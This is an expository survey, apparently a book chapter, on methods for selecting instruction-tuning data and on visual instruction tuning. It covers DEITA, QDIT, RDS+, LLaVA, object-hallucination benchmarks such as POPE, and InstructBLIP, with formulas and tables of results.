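Mixing by hand takes many training runs, so researchers have looked for formulas to choose the examples. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu et al., 2024) introduced DEITA, which selects examples for complexity, quality, and diversity. One small model scores the complexity of the instruction and another scores the quality of the response. Both were trained on ratings from a proprietary model. DEITA multiplies the two scores, ranks the pool by the product, and takes examples from the top down. To keep the selection diverse, it skips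 any example too similar to one it has already taken.

QDIT, from Bukharin and colleagues' *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (2024), makes the trade-off explicit:

f = (1 − α) · diversity + α · quality

Diversity here means how much an example would improve the chosen set's coverage of the whole pool. It has to be recalculated after each choice, because an example adds little once a similar one is in the set. Take two candidates:

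| Candidate | Quality | Diversity | f at α = 0.5 | f at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The second candidate ranks higher at α = 0.5, the first ranks higher at α = 0.9, and they tie at α = 2/3. The formula doesn't determine the right α, so a developer has to find it by training models.

Another common score, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), is the response's perplexity given the instruction divided by its perplexity without it. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. A ratio near 1 means that the instruction hardly helped the model predict the response, and selectors treat such examples as hard and therefore useful.

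Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, tested that assumption by measuring how much each example helped a model with related tasks when they put it in the prompt. In one pool, the hardest tenth and the most helpful tenth shared 10.1 percent of their examples, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. Their helpfulness-based selector mostly did better than IFD and DEITA, but their main comparisons don't include random selection.

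### Selection against random choice

Leaving out the random baseline matters, because many selectors fail to beat it. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, had each method choose 10,000 examples for one test at a time, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from 5.8 million. These are average scores over seven tests for Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
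|---|---|---|
| Random, equal numbers from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity, GTR embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Similarity, RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Of the six selectors tested on both pools, four did worse with the larger one. A bigger pool probably contains more strange examples with extreme scores, and a method that takes the top of a ranking will select them.

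The best method, RDS+, passes every example through the model to be trained, averages the internal vectors with more weight on later tokens, and picks the examples closest to sample questions from the test. When each method selected one set of 326,000 examples for all seven tests, the model trained on the RDS+ selection scored 50.9, compared with 49.5 for the hand-mixed Tülu 2 data and 47.5 for random selection. The only other method to beat random selection was GTR, by half a point. Selection also takes computation, and the paper estimates that the gain from RDS+ justifies it only for sets of roughly 326,000 examples or more.

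The result on the Tülu 3 pool is awkward for careful mixing. Ivison and colleagues chose 939,000 examples from the source datasets at their full size and tuned Llama 3.1 8B:

| Data | Average |
|---|---|
| Random | 74.6 |
| Random, equal numbers from each source | 74.7 |
| Lambert and colleagues' mixture | 73.3 |
| RDS+ with sample questions from the tests | 76.1 |
| RDS+ with general user requests instead | 67.3 |

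Random selection scored more than a point higher than the mixture people had spent months adjusting, but the seven tests don't cover safety or exact constraints, which the hand-made mixture was partly built for. The random draws also came from datasets that Lambert and colleagues had already picked, so people had done much of the selection.

The last row is a bigger problem for RDS+, which scored 7 points below random selection on the Tülu 3 pool when it had no questions from the tests. The paper says the method works well without them, and on the older Tülu 2 pool it did (50.4, against 47.5 for random). Much of the advantage of RDS+ may come from having examples of the test questions.

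### Two selectors from 2026

Newer methods usually do include a random baseline. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, have the model answer each instruction five times with a lot of randomness, and turn every answer into a vector of length 1. They calculate

score = 0.6 · D + 0.4 · I

D is 1 minus the squared length of the average vector, so it is zero if all five answers are the same. I is the share of the variation that lies outside its main direction. If the answers fall into two groups of identical vectors, all the variation lies along one line and I is zero. The method sorts the instructions into 1,000 clusters by meaning and selects the highest-scoring instructions from each. It does not measure the quality of the response the model will train on.

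Averages over tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding, with 10,000 chosen examples and five seeds, were:

| Model and pool | All data | Random | Answer divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 47.15 | 46.06 | 50.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, WizardLM | 49.55 | 48.03 | 51.73 |
| Llama 3 8B, chain of thought | 40.22 | 38.65 | 45.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 64.02 | 66.76 | 69.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WizardLM | 63.30 | 64.74 | 67.64 |
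| Qwen2.5 7B, chain of thought | 59.42 | 60.13 | 62.71 |

The gains over random selection are 2 to 6 points, and they largely persist when one model picks the examples and another is trained on them. Llama 3 scored 50.19 with examples picked by Qwen2.5. But the method is sensitive to its settings. With 2,000 clusters instead of 1,000, the first result drops to 45.91, which is below random selection, and using either half of the score alone gives less than 44.

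Both models were also already instruction-tuned. Qwen2.5 did worse when trained on all the data than on a random 10,000 examples, which suggests that these old datasets were damaging it. A selection method could therefore score better partly because its subset damages the model less.

*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test of selection on a carefully mixed dataset, because it chooses 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture itself. The method trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each conversation by up to 64 active features out of 16,384, and then selects examples that cover many features. It raises each feature's total to the power 0.85, so a second equally strong example of the same feature adds about 0.8 as much as the first. It also weights examples by DEITA's quality score. The method took about 7 hours on one processor, compared with 37 for MIG,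 which needs a language model to tag the whole pool.

They tuned five base models. The accuracy column averages six benchmarks, and the judged column combines three tests graded by a model judge:

| Base model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, H-MSAE | Judged, random | Judged, H-MSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 61.52 | 63.19 | 25.13 | 29.42 |
| Qwen3 4B | 76.35 | 77.35 | 34.73 | 39.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.75 | 80.26 | 38.91 | 42.96 |
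| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.56 | 63.03 | 36.06 | 40.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.14 | 60.66 | 37.12 | 41.89 |

The judged scores rise by 4 to 5 points for every model. The accuracy gains are small for the two smaller Qwen models and disappear for Llama and Mistral. On Llama, random selection was the most accurate of the methods that chose 50,000 examples. The large gain for Qwen3 8B probably isn't real. The model tuned on randomly selected data scored 66.7 on MMLU, which looks like a failed run because every other version scored about 78.

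The older selectors had mixed results in the same experiment. Averaged across both columns, QDIT scored 1.2 to 3.1 points higher than random selection for all five models, while DEITA scored lower than random selection for three of them.

### Equal length and new base models

H-MSAE deliberately selects more long conversations, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. To control for this, Cui and colleagues gave random selection the same length distribution and trained Qwen3 4B with three seeds. H-MSAE's lead in the judged score fell from 4.3 points in the single runs above to 1.9, and its lead in the overall average was 2.2 points. Selecting by DEITA's quality score alone, again with matched lengths, came within 0.7 points of the full method. More than half of the judged gain therefore seems to come from length, and most of the remaining overall gain seems to come from an existing quality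 score rather than the new features.

Whether selecting a subset helps depends on the base model. All three Qwen3 models had a better overall average with the 50,000 examples selected by H-MSAE than with the full 939,000. Llama 3.1 8B did better with the full mixture, scoring 70.43 on accuracy against 63.03 with the subset. Lambert and colleagues built the mixture around Llama 3.1, and Qwen3 may have needed less of it because it learned more of the relevant skills in pretraining.

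Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on this point in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (EMNLP 2025). They tuned many base models on a range of code, math and general datasets, producing more than 1,000 models under controlled conditions. The perplexity of the training data predicted improvement most consistently. Datasets to which the base model already assigned high probability helped more, and perplexity often predicted gains better than a dataset's similarity to the test did. This fits the very poor results that Ivison and colleagues got from choosing the highest-perplexity examples.

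Perplexity depends on both the dataset and the model, so the same data can suit one model and not another. Harada and colleagues found that some pairings of training data and task helped every base model, while the effects of others varied a great deal between models. A ranking of datasets made with one base model may therefore need checking on the next, and the easiest check is a comparison with a random sample of the same size.

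## LLaVA: instruction tuning with images, 2023

In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) extended the approach of *Self-Instruct* and Alpaca from text to images. They had a language model write questions and answers about photographs, then tuned a model called LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) on them. They describe this as the first attempt at instruction tuning with images, although MultiInstruct, a collection of labeled visual tasks phrased as instructions, had appeared a few months earlier. The language model that wrote LLaVA's data was not given the photographs, and much of the later research concerns the errors this may have caused.

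### Models that captioned whatever the question

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 includes a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi in traffic. Liu and colleagues asked several models what was unusual about it, and compared their answers with the one OpenAI had published:

| Model | Answer |
|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | "a man is sitting on the back of a yellow cab" |
| OpenFlamingo | "The man is drying his clothes on the hood of his car." |
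| LLaVA | A man is ironing on the back of a van, which is an odd and possibly unsafe place to do it. |
| GPT-4 | A man is ironing on a board attached to the roof of a moving taxi. |

BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo each join a pretrained language model to a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a sequence of numerical vectors. They were trained to predict the text that accompanies images, which is usually a description, so they are likely to produce a caption whatever the user asks, just as FLAN's base model continued an English sentence when asked to translate it. When Liu and colleagues asked BLIP-2 to explain a meme, it repeated the meme's text.

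LLaVA answered the question, but it didn't reliably identify what was in the picture. When asked in a new conversation what was happening in the same scene, it described the man as holding a portable ladder, probably mistaking the ironing board for one.

### A teacher that reads captions and boxes

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the training data. The version they used accepted only text, so they described each image to it with captions and the coordinates of boxes drawn around objects. The images came from COCO, a public collection in which people had written five captions for each photograph and marked each object of 80 common kinds with a box. Four numbers give each box's position as fractions of the image's width and height.

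GPT-4 received the captions and boxes, along with a few handwritten examples of the desired output. These examples were the only human writing that Liu and colleagues added. The prompt for conversations told GPT-4 to answer as if it were seeing the image, and to ask only questions that had definite answers. This is what went in and came out for one photograph, shortened:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
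| Captions (input) | Five sentences, including "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV." |
| Boxes (input) | 12 boxes: three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and four cars. One person is at [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]. |
| Conversation (output) | Where is the vehicle parked? In an underground parking area, probably a public garage. |
| Description (output) | Three people are packing an SUV. There are two backpacks and two suitcases around it, and other cars behind it. |
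| Reasoning (output) | What challenges do these people face? They have to fit in all the luggage without blocking the driver's view. |

The full dataset has about 158,000 examples on roughly 80,000 images: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions. Liu and colleagues also tried generating examples with ChatGPT, but found that GPT-4 wrote better ones, especially about where objects were in the image.

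### From image patches to word vectors

LLaVA has three parts. Its vision encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions. Its language model is Vicuna, the LLaMA model tuned on shared ChatGPT conversations. A trained connector between them converts the encoder's vectors into inputs the language model can read.

CLIP cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes 224 / 14 = 16 squares along each side and 16 × 16 = 256 in all. For each square, CLIP produces a vector of 1,024 numbers that also reflects the rest of the image. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna represents every text token as a vector of 5,120 numbers, so the image vectors have the wrong length. LLaVA's connector fixes this with a single matrix multiplication:

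H = W · Z

Z has 1,024 rows and 256 columns, one column for each image vector. W has 5,120 rows and 1,024 columns, so H has 5,120 rows and 256 columns. Each column of H takes the place of one token. The image therefore uses 256 of the 2,048 tokens that Vicuna can process at once, which leaves 1,792 for the question and answer.

W contains 5,120 × 1,024 = 5,242,880 numbers, or about 0.04 percent of the model's parameters. With the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, W contains 4,194,304. BLIP-2 and Flamingo, the Google DeepMind model that OpenFlamingo imitates, have much more elaborate connectors. Liu and colleagues chose a simple one so that they could test different training data quickly, and left the search for better designs to later work.

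The training objective is the same as for text, except that the model also uses the image to predict each token of the answer.

### Two stages of training

At the start, W contains random numbers and its output means nothing to Vicuna. Training everything at once could damage the language model while it tries to make sense of this noise, so Liu and colleagues trained the connector first:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
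|---|---|---|
| Data | 595,000 images with web captions | The 158,000 examples from GPT-4 |
| Vision encoder | Frozen | Frozen |
| Connector W | Trained | Trained |
| Language model | Frozen | Trained |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 3 |
| Time on eight processors | Under 4 hours | Under 10 hours |

Each example in the first stage pairs an image with one of 11 ways of asking for a brief description, and the target response is the image's original caption. Liu and colleagues selected the captions from a collection of about three million to cover many concepts, ignoring phrases that appeared fewer than three times and taking at most 100 captions for any very common phrase.

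After this stage the model can only caption images, much like BLIP-2, but Vicuna can now use the image vectors. Liu and colleagues separately fine-tuned LLaVA on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, and found that skipping the stage lowered accuracy from 90.9 to 85.8 percent.

The connector also seems to pass on concepts that its training data lacks. LLaVA recognised Elon Musk in a portrait and in a meme of him dressed as a dog, although he appears in the data for neither training stage. CLIP had presumably learned his face, and Vicuna had already learned his name. This resembles LIMA's account of text models, in which tuning gives access to knowledge from pretraining.

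### Which kinds of data helped

To measure the effect of the data, Liu and colleagues built LLaVA-Bench. Its COCO version has 90 questions about 30 images, with one question of each of the three types per image. LLaVA answers from the image, while text-only GPT-4 answers from the captions and bounding boxes. GPT-4 then grades both answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. LLaVA's score is its grade as a percentage of GPT-4's, so a grade of 6 for LLaVA and 8 for GPT-4 would give 75%.

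| Training data for stage 2 | Conversation | Description | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Conversations only | 76.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 81.0 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Descriptions and reasoning only | 81.5 | 73.3 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| All three types | 83.1 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 |

Conversations alone produced about four-fifths of the total gain. Adding roughly 9,000 examples of the other two types raised the score by 6.7 points, and the remaining 91,000 or so added only 4.6 more, so, as with text, a small amount of a new kind of data seems to help a lot.

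Oddly, the model that had never trained on conversations did better on conversational questions than the model trained only on conversations. This may be because it had seen more examples in total, or because descriptions and reasoning taught it to write longer answers and the judge gives credit for detail.

Liu and colleagues made a harder version with 60 questions about 24 varied images, including paintings, sketches and memes, and described each image in detail by hand. LLaVA scored 67.3 overall, BLIP-2 38.1 and OpenFlamingo 19.1. LLaVA's lead over BLIP-2 was small on conversational questions (57.3 against 54.6). Most of its advantage came from descriptions and reasoning questions, which call for longer answers than BLIP-2 usually gives.

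### A test made like the training data

The score of 85.1 is a weaker measure of visual ability than it appears. The 90 questions came from the same pipeline as the training data and covered the same kind of photograph, so imitating GPT-4's habits raises a model's score. GPT-4 was also the judge, and it received only captions and bounding boxes, not the image itself. If LLaVA mentioned a red umbrella that no caption covered, GPT-4 could not check whether the umbrella was there.

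Many of the reasoning questions also require little information from the image. For example, someone told only that people are packing a car can say what challenges those people face. This may be why LLaVA scored 96.5 on reasoning but only 75.3 on description, where specific details matter more.

The harder version avoids some of these problems because people wrote its descriptions and chose its questions. On this version, LLaVA wrongly said that a refrigerator containing strawberries and yogurt had strawberry-flavored yogurt in it. But the test has only 24 images, and the judge still worked from text.

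Results on ScienceQA also indicate how much a model can do without seeing the image. When LLaVA and text-only GPT-4 disagreed, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decide. Accuracy rose from 90.9 to 92.5 percent, with gains even on questions that came with an image. In one example, LLaVA answered that a rocking chair in a picture was made of silk, and GPT-4 chose wood because chairs are usually made of it.

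### Details the teacher could not see

The main criticism of LLaVA's data is that a teacher that cannot see the image will fill gaps with plausible guesses, and the student will learn to do the same. The SUV example shows how this can happen. One backpack has the box [0.755, 0.413, 0.846, 0.692], and one suitcase has the box [0.758, 0.413, 0.845, 0.690]. The boxes overlap by about 95 percent, so COCO's annotators almost certainly labeled one bag twice. GPT-4 could not check, and described two backpacks and two suitcases. It also placed one backpack near the SUV's left rear wheel, although neither the captions nor the boxes mention a wheel.

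A student model trained on this description learns to mention four bags when the image shows three. Over thousands of such examples, it could learn to mention objects that such scenes usually contain, even when the image doesn't show them. Researchers call this error object hallucination.

### Measuring invented objects

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) measured the error in two ways in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They first asked models to describe COCO images and compared the objects mentioned with COCO's labels. The table below includes two other image chat models from 2023, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP was trained mainly on labeled datasets with short answers.

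| Model | Request | Average length | Mentioned objects that were invented | Answers with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Short caption | 64.3 | 10.5% | 32.7% |
| LLaVA | Brief description | 90.7 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Short caption | 24.7 | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Brief description | 116.2 | 9.2% | 31.5% |
| InstructBLIP | Short caption | 8.5 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| InstructBLIP | Brief description | 7.5 | 2.5% | 3.4% |

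Nearly two-thirds of LLaVA's descriptions mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the image. Longer answers have more room for mistakes, and small changes in the request made a large difference. But length can't fully explain the errors, because MiniGPT-4's descriptions were longer than LLaVA's and half as likely to mention a nonexistent object.

Li and colleagues wanted a measure that depended less on wording, so they created POPE. It asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 COCO images, with three present and three absent objects for each. The absent objects come from one of three sources: a random choice, the most common objects in the dataset, or the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture. For a table with plates, the last method might ask about a fork. These are the accuracies, where guessing gives 50:

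| Model | Random | Common | Often seen together | "Yes" answers in the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 54.4 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 99.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 66.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 | 81.4 | 74.4 | 69.0% |

LLaVA said yes to almost everything. POPE's main score, F1, partly hides this. It combines precision P, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of present objects that the model confirms:

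F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that always answers yes has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 66.7 on a scale of 100. LLaVA scored 67.0 in the last test, only 0.3 points higher.

LLaVA may have learned to agree with questions, because its training examples rarely required it to contradict one. Its "yes" answers therefore don't show that it saw forks that weren't there. Li and colleagues checked that "yes" and "no" answers matched what models wrote in their captions, but only for MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, whose answers were more balanced. The errors in LLaVA's descriptions are better evidence that it invents objects.

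Li and colleagues also found that 46 percent of the objects LLaVA invented were among the ten most common in COCO. In images with a dining table, 56 percent of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. They attribute this to the instruction data, most of which used COCO images. That is plausible, but people and chairs are common in photographs generally, so pretraining could have produced a similar pattern.

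### Teaching a model to say no

If a model agrees because its training data contains no examples of disagreement, the obvious remedy is to add questions with false premises. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* with LRV-Instruction, a set of 400,000 examples. GPT-4 again wrote the examples without seeing the images, but it worked from much fuller descriptions, with about 21 captioned regions per image. The researchers also limited answers to 30 words to reduce invented details. Ten annotators checked 500 examples and found 85 percent of the answers acceptable.

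The negative instructions are of three kinds. Some mention an object that isn't in the picture, such as a zebra in a picture of elephants. Some give a real object the wrong properties, such as the wrong clothes for a woman in the picture. Others get a fact wrong, such as the name of a person or event in a news photograph.

The researchers then retrained mPLUG-Owl, a 7-billion-parameter model whose original training had included LLaVA's data, and replaced only that part with LRV-Instruction. Its accuracy on POPE was:

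| Absent objects | With LLaVA's data | With LRV-Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52 | 86 |
| Common | 57 | 73 |
| Often seen together | 60 | 65 |

The new data also had shorter answers and more kinds of tasks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the negative instructions. Another experiment isolated it by varying their share of the training data. With no negative instructions, the model answered fewer than one in ten negative questions correctly. With equal numbers of positive and negative instructions, it correctly answered 92 percent of the positive questions and more than 80 percent of the negative ones. With only negative instructions, its accuracy on positive questions fell to 10 percent, because it had learned to answer no to everything.

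*Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) also explains the effect as learning to respond "No" to misleading instructions. This is useful, but it isn't the same as examining the image more carefully. The gain in the table shrinks from 34 points to 5 as the absent objects become more plausible. A model can reject a zebra in a kitchen from general knowledge, but it has to check the image for a missing fork. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists other data-based remedies, including adding counterfactual examples and removing errors from existing datasets.

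### A teacher that sees the image

By late 2023, OpenAI offered GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepted images. In *To See is to Believe*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) used it to write LVIS-Instruct4V, a dataset of 110,000 conversations and 110,000 descriptions. The images again came from COCO, but with more detailed object labels. The researchers found that the older data contained wrong answers about details like color and location, and that the new instructions mentioned such details more often.

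They tested the data on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's successor, which also learns from labeled datasets. Keeping the model and the rest of its training the same, they replaced the examples written by text-only GPT-4 with the new conversations. VisWiz in the table contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and MM-Vet tests combinations of skills such as reading text and counting:

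| Data for LLaVA-1.5 13B | LLaVA-Bench, varied images | MM-Vet | VisWiz | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From text-only GPT-4 | 70.7 | 35.4 | 53.6 | 85.9 |
| From GPT-4V | 76.7 | 40.2 | 51.4 | 85.3 |
| Both, with the new descriptions | 71.3 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 86.0 |

The new conversations raised the two scores from a model judge but didn't help with VisWiz or POPE. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the POPE score fell from 85.9 to 84.0. This suggests that the teacher's guesses weren't the main reason for LLaVA's poor POPE results, since replacing them should then have raised the score. LLaVA-1.5 already scored 85.9 with the old conversations, so other changes must have stopped the model from always answering yes.

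POPE can miss errors in longer answers, however. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, counted invented objects in the descriptions of two 7-billion-parameter models. At least one appeared in 52.9 percent of LLaVA-1.5's answers, compared with 28.1 percent for ShareGPT4V, a similar model whose training included captions from GPT-4V. Yet their F1 scores on POPE were almost identical, at 85.9 and 85.7. ShareGPT4V also trained on twice as many image-caption pairs, so GPT-4V's access to the images may not explain the whole difference. This is still the best sign in these comparisons that a teacher model with access to the images reduces invented objects in free description, where they matter most.

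### Training on the words that need the image

Lee and Hwang looked for a remedy that needs no new data. For each example, they calculated how much the image helps the model to predict the answer:

gain = loss without the image − loss with the image

A heavily blurred image was used in place of a missing one. For the answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl", the gain was 0.923 with the matching photograph, meaning the model's perplexity fell by a factor of e^0.923, or about 2.5. With a picture of a cat of another color, the gain was 0.409. A picture of a dog made the answer less likely, so the gain was −0.520. The same calculation works for single tokens. In LLaVA-1.5's training data, "black" had a gain of 6.08 in one example and "the" had 0.03.

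They kept the 70 percent of image examples with the highest gain and computed the loss only on the tokens in those examples that were above the same threshold. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 52.9 to 47.0 percent, and scores on general vision tests rose slightly. POPE scores barely changed.

The choice of tokens mattered more than the choice of examples. Selecting whole examples alone lowered the score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, from 65.5 to 57.6, although the paper says that this version beat the original model on every benchmark it compared. Selecting tokens as well raised the score to 66.3. Descriptions improved modestly, but nearly half still contained something that wasn't in the image.

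### Invented objects in 2025 and 2026

POPE is no longer much use for comparing strong models. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people recheck its labels. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3 percent were wrong and another 13.8 percent were unclear. For example, COCO's annotators had labeled a scooter as a motorcycle. With corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 fell to tenth. *DASH* (2025) found that current models rarely say that an absent object is present on POPE, and that many of the cases where they seem to are labeling errors.

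Models still make many mistakes on harder tests. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) asked 29 models about objects across several images, and their average accuracy was 36.1 percent. The best two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, reached 64.4 and 63.1 percent.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, tested newer models under pressure from misleading text. They generated 124 scenes, each containing an out-of-place object and missing an expected one. They asked about both objects, sometimes after a false statement such as "I am certain there is no" followed by the name of an object in plain view. They used four increasing levels of pressure: no statement, "I suspect", "I believe" and "I am certain".

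Their robustness score summarises the error rates e₀ to e₃ at these steps:

average error = (e₀/2 + e₁ + e₂ + e₃/2) / 3

If a model's errors rose from 10 to 20, 30 and 40 percent, the average would be 25 percent. The researchers calculate this separately for present and absent objects, and subtract the mean of the two from 100. Some of the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
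| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 37.7 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.8 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 72.3 | 61.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5 | 91.5 |

The best models were still wrong on 11 to 15 percent of the questions. The researchers designed the scenes and statements to mislead, so these figures aren't the models' error rates in ordinary use. Small differences between the models also mean little, because the published figures aren't fully consistent. For instance, GPT-5.2's precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 87 percent, rather than the published 85.7.

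The kind of error has also changed. On this test, GPT-5.2 seldom invented objects, and its usual mistake was to say that a visible object was absent. When it said an object was present, it was right 97.6 percent of the time, but it confirmed only 80.5 percent of the objects that were there.

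## InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Vision-Flan: labelled visual tasks against generated conversation

LLaVA was trained on questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote. Other researchers built image datasets the way Google had built FLAN, by rewording labeled datasets as instructions and keeping some kinds of task out of training. Answers in labeled datasets are mostly a word or two long, while those in generated conversations are several sentences long. A model trained on both has to infer which kind the user wants, and early models often gave the wrong one.

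### Held-out tasks for images

Xu, Shen and Huang (2022) published the first such collection, *MultiInstruct*, four months before LLaVA. It has 62 tasks from 21 public datasets. They took 34 tasks from earlier research and derived the other 28 from the same labels. For example, they turned captioning a marked region into the easier task of choosing the right caption from a list. Two experts wrote five instructions for each task.

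They tuned OFA, a 472-million-parameter model that represents words, images and box coordinates as tokens in a single vocabulary. They then tested it on nine new tasks, four of them from commonsense reasoning, a category they held out completely. The table shows six of the nine, averaged over five wordings of the instruction. The score for reading text is ROUGE-L and the others are accuracies:

| Held-out task | Untuned | Tuned with task names | Tuned with instructions | Tuned on text tasks only |
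|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 0.4 | 29.0 | 31.2 | 2.0 |
| Does the image entail a sentence? | 41.9 | 55.7 | 55.1 | 14.9 |
| Spatial relations, true or false | 35.3 | 53.8 | 53.9 | 36.4 |
| Answering by marking a region | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| Reading text in memes | 17.6 | 36.3 | 62.4 | 1.2 |
| Type of disaster | 9.6 | 62.7 | 56.0 | 38.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from the instructions rather than from training on many tasks at once. This is clearly true for marking regions and reading memes, where the model has to produce an unusual kind of answer. On most of the other tasks, a task name did about as well as instructions. Their report that instructions beat task names on all nine tasks holds only for the best of the five wordings. Averaged over all five, task names did better on two tasks. The tuned model also barely beat guessing on spatial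 relations.

The last column shows the results when they tuned OFA on 832 text tasks from Natural Instructions and no images. Average scores fell on five of the nine image tasks. In the three tasks they examined, the model's text tokens attended less to the image, which may explain the drop. Mixing the text tasks with the image tasks avoided most of the drop. It also made results vary less across wordings on six of the nine tasks, but it didn't reliably raise image scores.

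Training OFA with five instructions per task instead of one raised the average score from 42.8 to 47.8 and more than halved the relative spread between wordings. This agrees with T0's result rather than FLAN's, and OFA, like T0, is a fairly small encoder-decoder.

### InstructBLIP's two kinds of held-out data

In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the same design to a model built around a large language model. They collected 26 datasets and wrote 10 to 15 templates for each task. They trained on 13 of the datasets, including LLaVA's, and tested on the other 13. Five of the test datasets contained new examples of tasks used in training. The other eight covered four kinds of task withheld entirely from training: visual reasoning, questions about videos, conversation about an image, and image classification.

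They started from BLIP-2 and trained only its connector. These are some of the results with two different language models:

| Test | Kind of task | Flan-T5 11B, before | After | Vicuna 13B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Familiar | 64.5 | 70.6 | 61.0 | 63.1 |
| VizWiz | Familiar | 29.4 | 30.9 | 19.6 | 33.4 |
| GQA (reasoning) | New | 44.6 | 47.9 | 41.0 | 49.5 |
| VSR (spatial relations) | New | 68.2 | 65.6 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
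| Visual Dialog | New | 46.9 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| iVQA (videos) | New | 45.8 | 53.8 | 23.5 | 51.0 |

InstructBLIP's gains on new kinds of task were very uneven. Performance improved most on video questions, but the model processes a video as four still images, so these questions closely resemble the image questions in its training and require few new skills. Performance hardly improved on conversation, and one VSR score fell.

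### A connector that reads the instruction

BLIP-2's connector, the Q-Former, has a fixed set of trained query vectors. Each query gathers information from the vision encoder's output, and the Q-Former passes one vector per query to the language model. In BLIP-2, these vectors depend only on the image, not on what the user asks. InstructBLIP also feeds the instruction into the Q-Former, where its tokens interact with the queries. A question about the clock in a kitchen photograph can therefore produce different image vectors from a question about the chairs.

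Dai and colleagues retrained the model without this feature, and scores fell on all five held-out datasets they checked. With the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, the drop ranged from 1 point on GQA to 15.4 on iVQA. A connector that compresses the image has to discard some information, so giving it the question first helps. LLaVA avoids the problem by passing a vector for every image square to the language model, which can then use the ones relevant to the question.

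They also balanced the datasets by sampling each in proportion to the square root of its size. If dataset d has S_d examples, its share is

√S_d / Σᵢ √Sᵢ

With only three of their datasets, the shares would be:

| Dataset | Examples | Share by size | Share by square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA | 9,000 | 1.0% | 7.4% |
| VQAv2 | 82,000 | 9.2% | 22.4% |
| OCR-VQA | 800,000 | 89.8% | 70.1% |

FLAN's cap of 3,000 would have given each dataset a third of the sampling weight. Dai and colleagues then adjusted some weights by hand. Balancing mattered less than the connector. Removing the balancing changed scores on the held-out datasets by between −4.4 and +0.4 points.

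### Instruction tuning against multitask training

Dai and colleagues also repeated FLAN's test of whether the instructions matter. They trained one model on the same data without instructions and another with only a label for the task and dataset. Both matched the instruction-tuned model on the training datasets. On held-out datasets, they did no better than untuned BLIP-2, while the instruction-tuned model did clearly better.

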